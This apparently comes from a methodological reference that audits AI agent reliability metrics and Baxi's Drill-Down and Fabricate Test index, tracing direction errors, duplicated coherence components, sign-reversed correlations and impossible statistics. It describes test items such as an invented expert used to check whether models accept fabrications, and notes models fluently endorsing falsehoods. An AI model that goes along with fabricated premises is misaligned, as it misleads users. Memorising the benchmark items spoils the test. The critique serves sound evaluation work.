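| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. As the agent improves, its score falls until it succeeds half the time, then rises. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder tasks. The researchers think this is probably because the models consistently failed those tasks. With only five runs, the formula also gives an agent with a 50% chance of success an average score of 0.20 instead of 0.

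Pass^k, the rate at which an agent succeeds in all of k runs, gives no credit for consistent failure, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends reporting this kind of measure. But pass^k can never exceed accuracy, so it will usually correlate with capability more strongly than outcome consistency does. A designer can instead report accuracy and outcome consistency side by side, which makes a consistently failing agent easy to spot.

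The robustness metrics still depend on original accuracy, even though they divide by it. Suppose rewording reduces two models' log-odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)], by the same 0.5. A model that starts at 95% accuracy falls to 92% and keeps 97% of its accuracy. One that starts at 50% falls to 38% and keeps only 76%. The stronger model looks more robust, although the disturbance was equally large on the log-odds scale. On a multiple-choice test, a weak model can instead look more robust, because a model that only guesses stays at about chance accuracy after rewording and can score 100%.

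Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it downward. Even if rewording has no effect, chance will push the ratio above 1 for some models and below 1 for others, and the cap removes only the upward errors. These errors are larger relative to accuracy when a model succeeds on few tasks, so the cap lowers the ratio more for weak models.

Of the index's components, predictability depends most directly on accuracy. If an agent always states 100% confidence, the Brier metric equals its accuracy. If it always states 90%, the metric is 0.19 + 0.8 × accuracy. An increase in accuracy from 50% to 80% would then raise predictability from 0.59 to 0.83, even though the agent's stated confidence hadn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, so predictability probably followed accuracy quite closely there.

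These formulas can also give a useless agent high scores. An agent that always fails in the same way and reports zero confidence each time would score 1 for outcome consistency, both action metrics and predictability. Its robustness would be undefined because the formula would divide by an accuracy of zero.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability is only one option. They respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway by arguing that a perfectly accurate model would succeed every time, but current agents are far from perfect. That is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show that their index predicts failures better than capability does. A designer could test this by taking capability scores from benchmarks other than GAIA and τ-bench, then using these scores and the index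 to predict failures on a third set of tasks. Fifteen models would give a rough answer at best, since the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.50 would run from −0.02 to 0.81.

### When removing capability removes what users need

An index can be valid even if it correlates strongly with capability. A more capable model may handle reworded questions better, detect more contradictions and recover from more tool errors. If so, capability is one cause of robustness, and the correlation reflects a real benefit to users.

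Subtracting the effect of capability from the index could mislead a buyer. Suppose model A scores 0.90 for robustness and model B scores 0.70, but their capability scores predict 0.92 and 0.65. B is 0.05 above its prediction and A is 0.02 below, so an adjusted index would rank B first, even though a buyer who wants stable answers should choose A.

The adjusted score is better for judging a training method. A developer who trains a larger model and reports better robustness may only be reporting the effect of scale. To credit a new method, they should show an improvement over a model of similar capability trained without it. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that if robustness improves as models become more capable, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that persist, though this doesn't help a buyer who needs a robust model now.

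Comparing models with similar accuracy is another way to reduce the influence of capability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Accuracy no longer separates the best agents on it, so the paper measures outcome consistency, variation in the number of tokens, calibration and discrimination for five agents based on GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. An accuracy score would not have revealed that the agents' stated confidence followed the number of tool errors they had encountered, even though those errors were unrelated to whether they succeeded.

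Highly accurate models are harder to compare, because high accuracy forces outcome consistency upwards and leaves few failures from which to estimate discrimination. Similar accuracy on one test also doesn't guarantee similar capability. The two Qwen models that Faghih and colleagues tested had almost the same accuracy on the original mathematics problems, but the larger one was more stable under rewording. This could be because it is more capable on other tasks.

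*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts measures from Rabanser and colleagues, including success across runs, consistency, robustness and confidence accuracy. It reports them separately, so it doesn't have to decide how much capability should count towards a total score, and it sets a minimum for acceptable results before testing. Because the profile shows task success on its own, a bank would see if an agent was consistent only because it always failed.

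## Checking one published index from formula to claims

Readers can check much of a published index using only its definitions, its tables and a calculator. The Comprehension Integrity index is a useful example because such checks can find problems in its formula, its components and its main claims. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) introduced the index to measure "epistemic robustness", a model's ability to stay factually accurate when it has less information and someone tells it falsehoods.

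### The test

Baxi tested nine models on eight textbook concepts, including natural selection, recursion and Newton's second law. Each model first received a reference text about the concept at one of five compression levels, c. At c = 0 it saw the full text, and at c = 1 it saw none of it. GPT-5.1 then interviewed the model in five turns:

1. Explain the core idea.
2. Give a specific real-world example.
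3. Give a detail of that example that someone could verify, such as a date or a name.
4. Evaluate the view of an expert whom the interviewer has made up, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance".
5. Answer a follow-up question, if the model accepted the invented expert.

Three judge models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored each reply from 0 to 1 on two scales. The Factual Accuracy Rate (FAR) is 1 if every claim is correct. The Semantic Adherence Score (SAS) is 1 if the reply is fluent and relevant and directly addresses the prompt. The judges are instructed to ignore factual accuracy when scoring SAS, so this reference refers to SAS as coherence.

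The index has four components:

| Component | Definition |
|---|---|
| HOC (hallucination onset compression) | Highest compression level at which average accuracy is at least 0.70 |
| CRI (comprehension resilience index) | Area under the curve of coherence against compression, as a share of the maximum |
| FAR′ | Average accuracy of replies with coherence below 0.5 |
| SAS′ | Average coherence of replies with accuracy above 0.2 |

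The index has FAR′ in its denominator. o4-mini has the highest score (0.914), just ahead of Grok 4 Fast (0.911). Mistral Medium scores 0.752, and GPT-5 comes seventh with 0.534.

### Does a better component raise the index?

The first check is for direction. The designer or a reader takes one model's component scores, raises one to its best possible value, holds the others fixed and recalculates the index. If the index falls, the formula wrongly penalizes an improvement.

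The Comprehension Integrity index fails this check on factual accuracy. Raising o4-mini's FAR′ from 0.831 to a perfect 1.0 lowers the model's index from 0.914 to about 0.78, which would put it behind Grok 4 Fast. HOC can't offset the loss, because o4-mini's HOC is already at the maximum of 1.

HOC is the only component that rewards accuracy, but with five compression levels it can take only five values. A model that is 70% accurate without the reference text gets the same HOC as one that is 100% accurate. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, o4-mini and o3 all have an HOC of 1, but their index scores range from 0.468 to 0.914. Extra accuracy can't raise their HOC, and it lowers their index scores if it comes in incoherent replies.

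HOC's name is also slightly misleading. Baxi describes HOC as the level at which accuracy first falls below 0.70, but the formula takes the highest level at which accuracy is at least 0.70. A model with accuracies of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 would first fall below 0.70 at c = 0.25 and still get a perfect HOC.

Some of the printed figures don't fit either definition. As an example of a fluent model making factual errors, the paper gives o4-mini an average accuracy of 0.63 at c = 1, but an HOC of 1 requires at least 0.70 at that level. The 0.63 may come from a selection of replies, but the paper doesn't say so. Baxi discloses that an earlier submission miscalculated HOC, and cites this as a reason for publishing the code and data.

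### How rejecting a falsehood could cost points

FAR′ matters most on the fourth turn, where a good reply may not do what the interviewer asked. Suppose one model answers that it knows of no Professor Vance and stops there, while another discusses her thesis as if she existed. The scores below are invented, but they follow the judges' instructions:

| Reply | Accuracy | Coherence | Effect on the components |
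|---|---|---|---|
| Says it knows of no such professor | 1.0 | 0.4 | Lowers CRI, usually raises FAR′ |
| Discusses her thesis in detail | 0.1 | 1.0 | Raises CRI, doesn't count towards FAR′ or SAS′ |

The test is meant to encourage the first reply, but both of that reply's effects on the components count against the model. The second reply could hurt the model only by pulling its average accuracy at that compression level below 0.70.

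Whether this happened depends on how the judges scored refusals to play along. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated grading of university-level mathematical proofs, found that judge models penalised solvers for pointing out that a statement they had to prove was false. In one case, though, the deduction was only 0.1 out of 1, which wouldn't push a reply below the 0.5 limit for FAR′. Reading a few dozen fourth-turn replies alongside their scores would show whether the judges in Baxi's test were harsher.

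The printed instructions for scoring accuracy also omit the interviewer's question and the fact that the expert is invented. They do include the turn number, and Baxi writes that judges received the "turn context", which may have supplied the missing information. At c = 1 the instructions also leave out the reference text, so the judges, like the tested model, had to rely on their own knowledge.

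### Two components that measure coherence

CRI and SAS′ average the same coherence scores. CRI averages them across compression levels, while SAS′ leaves out replies with an accuracy of 0.2 or less. The two correlate at about 0.998 across the nine models, so they are practically duplicates.

Ranking the nine models by CRI alone gives almost the same order as the full index, with only two of the 36 model pairs reversed (Kendall's τ ≈ 0.89). The index is meant to measure factual robustness, but the judges who score CRI are instructed to ignore facts.

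The ranking can still be useful, since models that stay fluent and relevant when they lose their reference text may well be better for some jobs. But a buyer who used it to find a model that resists false information would be choosing mostly on a different property.

### The correlation with the invented expert

Baxi's main finding is that the ability to detect errors "strongly predicts overall robustness". The evidence is a rank correlation of −0.817 between accuracy on the fourth turn and the index. An appendix gives the correlation for every turn:

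| Turn | Correlation of accuracy with the index |
|---|---|
| 1. Core idea | −0.533 |
| 2. Example | −0.533 |
| 3. Verifiable detail | −0.483 |
| 4. Invented expert | −0.817 |
| 5. Follow-up | −0.167 |

Higher values are better for both accuracy and the index, so a negative correlation means that models that were more accurate about the invented expert tended to have lower index scores. Baxi concludes the opposite, that models which reject the invention consistently score higher.

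All five correlations between the index and accuracy, one per turn, are negative, though only the fourth differs significantly from zero. This fits the direction check, since the formula penalises some accurate replies and mostly rewards coherence. We would expect an index of factual robustness to rise with accuracy.

The third-turn correlation also differs between the text, where it is moderate and positive (0.53), and the appendix, where it is −0.483. The text uses the positive figure to contrast retrieving knowledge with detecting errors, but the appendix's figure would remove the contrast in sign.

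The analysis may have used failure rates instead of accuracy, in which case the correlation of −0.817 would support Baxi's claim. A later paper by Baxi (2026), *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, expands FAR as "Fabrication Acceptance Rate", for which lower is better. But the original paper defines FAR as accuracy, instructs the judges to score it that way, and uses it for all five turns, including three with no fabrication to accept. Recalculating the correlations from the judges' individual scores, which Baxi says are in the project's repository, would show which measure the analysis used.

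### Fluent falsehoods in the "robust" models

Another result in the paper points the same way. Baxi counts replies in a "danger zone" of high coherence and low accuracy and calls fluent falsehoods the most dangerous kind of output. The table shows each model's share of such replies and the label it received:

| Model | Label | Replies in the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | Robust | 17.0% |
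| o4-mini | Robust | 14.0% |
| Mistral Medium | Robust | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Competent | 23.0% |
| o3 | Competent | 14.0% |
| Phi-4 | Brittle | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Brittle | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | Brittle | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brittle | 1.5% |

The "robust" models averaged 13.7% and the "brittle" ones 5.75%. Baxi calls this pattern unexpected. Baxi's explanation is that brittle models lose coherence and accuracy together, which makes their failures obvious to users, while robust models have a language system sophisticated enough to stay fluent after their fact-checking fails.

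This explanation is possible, and an obvious failure is easier to catch. But it treats the failure that the test was designed to expose as a sign of sophistication. A simpler explanation is that the index rewards coherence, so models that remain fluent when they are wrong get higher scores. A designer could test the two explanations by having people check whether the incoherent replies of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku are confused or just decline to discuss an invented expert.

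Several labels also don't match the paper's thresholds. Anyone using the labels should first reassign them from the scores, though that won't help if the scores run in the wrong direction.

### Claims of no relation

Baxi also argues that the index measures something other than general capability, because its correlation with MMLU scores is only 0.12. That correlation is based on the six models with public MMLU scores, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.77 to 0.85, so the index could be almost unrelated to MMLU scores or strongly correlated with them.

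The p-value of 0.68 printed beside this correlation doesn't fit six models either. A correlation of 0.12 over six models gives a p-value of about 0.82, while 0.68 would fit about 14 models. The same mismatch appears in a check of the compression levels, where Baxi reports a Kendall's τ of 0.978 between rankings based on ten levels and on five. That value is impossible for nine models without ties, because a single swapped pair lowers τ to 0.944. One swap among 14 models would give 0.978. Both figures may therefore come from a different set of models, or from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

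The claim that robustness is "orthogonal" to model size has a similar weakness. Across nine models, robustness has a correlation of 0.083 with the logarithm of parameter count, with a published interval from −0.58 to 0.68. That interval is wide enough to include a strong relation in either direction, although Baxi writes that the intervals confirm the null results are stable. The analysis also depends on parameter counts of 175 billion for GPT-5 and 25 billion for o4-mini, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size.

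Even a precisely estimated correlation near zero would be only discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is missing and could come from a comparison with another team's test of whether models accept false premises.

### Agreement between the judges

The paper reports substantial agreement between the judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for accuracy and 0.79 for coherence. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort items into categories, but three judges gave scores on a continuous scale in this test. Baxi doesn't explain how the scores became categories or whether the kappas are averages over pairs of judges.

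One of the supporting figures is impossible as printed. The paper gives the variance between judges as 0.370 for replies with middling accuracy, but the variance of three numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.333. The printed figure may be a standard deviation, in which case the judges still differed widely on the replies that are hardest to grade.

The same three judges agreed much less about accuracy in a related test. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) asked models to explain concepts in exactly 35 words. The judges' agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two judges, was 0.90 on whether replies kept to the word limit but only 0.25 on whether the explanations were accurate. Part of the gap may come from the statistic, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all replies fall into one category, and most explanations in that test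 scored well. Still, 0.25 is low enough to make the 0.82 worth checking.

Even if the three judges agreed closely, they could all be wrong, for example by penalising a model for rejecting the interviewer's premise. Baxi lists the lack of human validation as a limitation and estimates that having experts grade all 1,800 turns would cost about $18,000, or $10 per turn. At that rate, grading 150 replies from the fourth turn would cost $1,500 and would test the most important scores.

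The count of 1,800 also needs explaining. It equals nine models times eight concepts, five compression levels and five turns, but the paper says that the fifth turn took place in only 18% of conversations, which would leave about 1,500 replies to grade.

### What the defence answers

CRI puts FAR′ in the denominator, so an incoherent reply lowers the score more if it is true than if it is false. Baxi defends this placement as a penalty for accuracy without coherence, which makes some sense because a reader can't do much with a correct fact inside an unintelligible reply. But CRI already penalises incoherence. A designer who wants to penalise useless replies could count the share that are incoherent, whether or not they are true.

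The paper also reports that the ranking is stable under other formulas. This answers the concern that the order depends on one arbitrary way of combining the components, but it doesn't show that the order reflects factual robustness. Two of the four components are near-copies of each other, so many formulas that include them will produce similar rankings, as different weights did for Senol and colleagues' index.

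A further check leaves out the fourth turn, because accuracy on that turn is used to calculate the index. This addresses the circularity, but it can't justify reading a negative correlation as a positive one.

Baxi acknowledges some of the remaining problems. A model may go along with the invented expert because it is following instructions, not because it believes the expert exists, and Baxi plans to test this by adding an instruction to put accuracy first. The difficulty of the invented claims also varied and was not controlled, and the eight concepts all come from textbooks, so the results may not extend to current events or disputed topics. The stated limitations do not include the direction of FAR′ or the sign of the correlations.

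Baxi also says the test is for diagnosis, not ranking models on a leaderboard. That would be a good reason to publish the components separately, and Baxi does recommend looking at all of them. But Baxi also suggests minimum index scores for high-stakes uses, where an error in direction could exclude the more accurate model.

### Reuse in a system that sets spending limits

Such an error can affect decisions when later work relies on it. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi proposes limiting how much money an AI agent may control according to its weakest score on three tests. One is the Drill-Down and Fabricate Test, and the paper cites the correlation of −0.817 as evidence that rejecting fabrications predicts robustness.

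The new paper replaces the Comprehension Integrity index with a simpler score:

epistemic robustness = [FAR + (1 − ECR)] / 2

FAR is now the share of fabrications that the agent accepts, and ECR is an "epistemic collapse ratio", for which lower is better. The printed formula fails the direction check because, with an ECR of 0, an agent that accepts every fabrication scores 1 and one that rejects them all scores 0.5. Baxi notes beside the formula that "in practice" the calculation uses 1 − FAR, which would reverse the two results and correct the direction. Anyone who implemented the equation as printed would reward agents for accepting fabrications, which is the opposite of what the paper intends.

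On Baxi's demonstration page, *Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent needs a robustness score of 0.90 to qualify for the top spending limit of 100 SOL, a cryptocurrency. A score of 0.50 allows at most 0.10 SOL. With the equation as printed, and high enough scores on the other tests, the agent that believed everything could control a thousand times as much money as the one that believed nothing false. The demonstration runs on a test network, so finding the mistake there would cost little money.

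### A checklist for published indices

1. Improve each component in turn, hold the others fixed, and check that the index improves.
2. Recalculate a few printed scores, and check that every statistic is possible for the stated number of models and judges.
3. Rank the models by each component alone. If one ranking nearly matches the index, ask whether that component measures the property in the index's name.
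4. Before interpreting a correlation, write down whether higher is better for each of its two columns.
5. Compare the figures in the text with those in the tables and appendices.
6. For every claim that two things are unrelated, find the number of models and calculate the interval.
7. Read some replies from the highest- and lowest-ranked models on the most important task, without looking at the judges' scores first.
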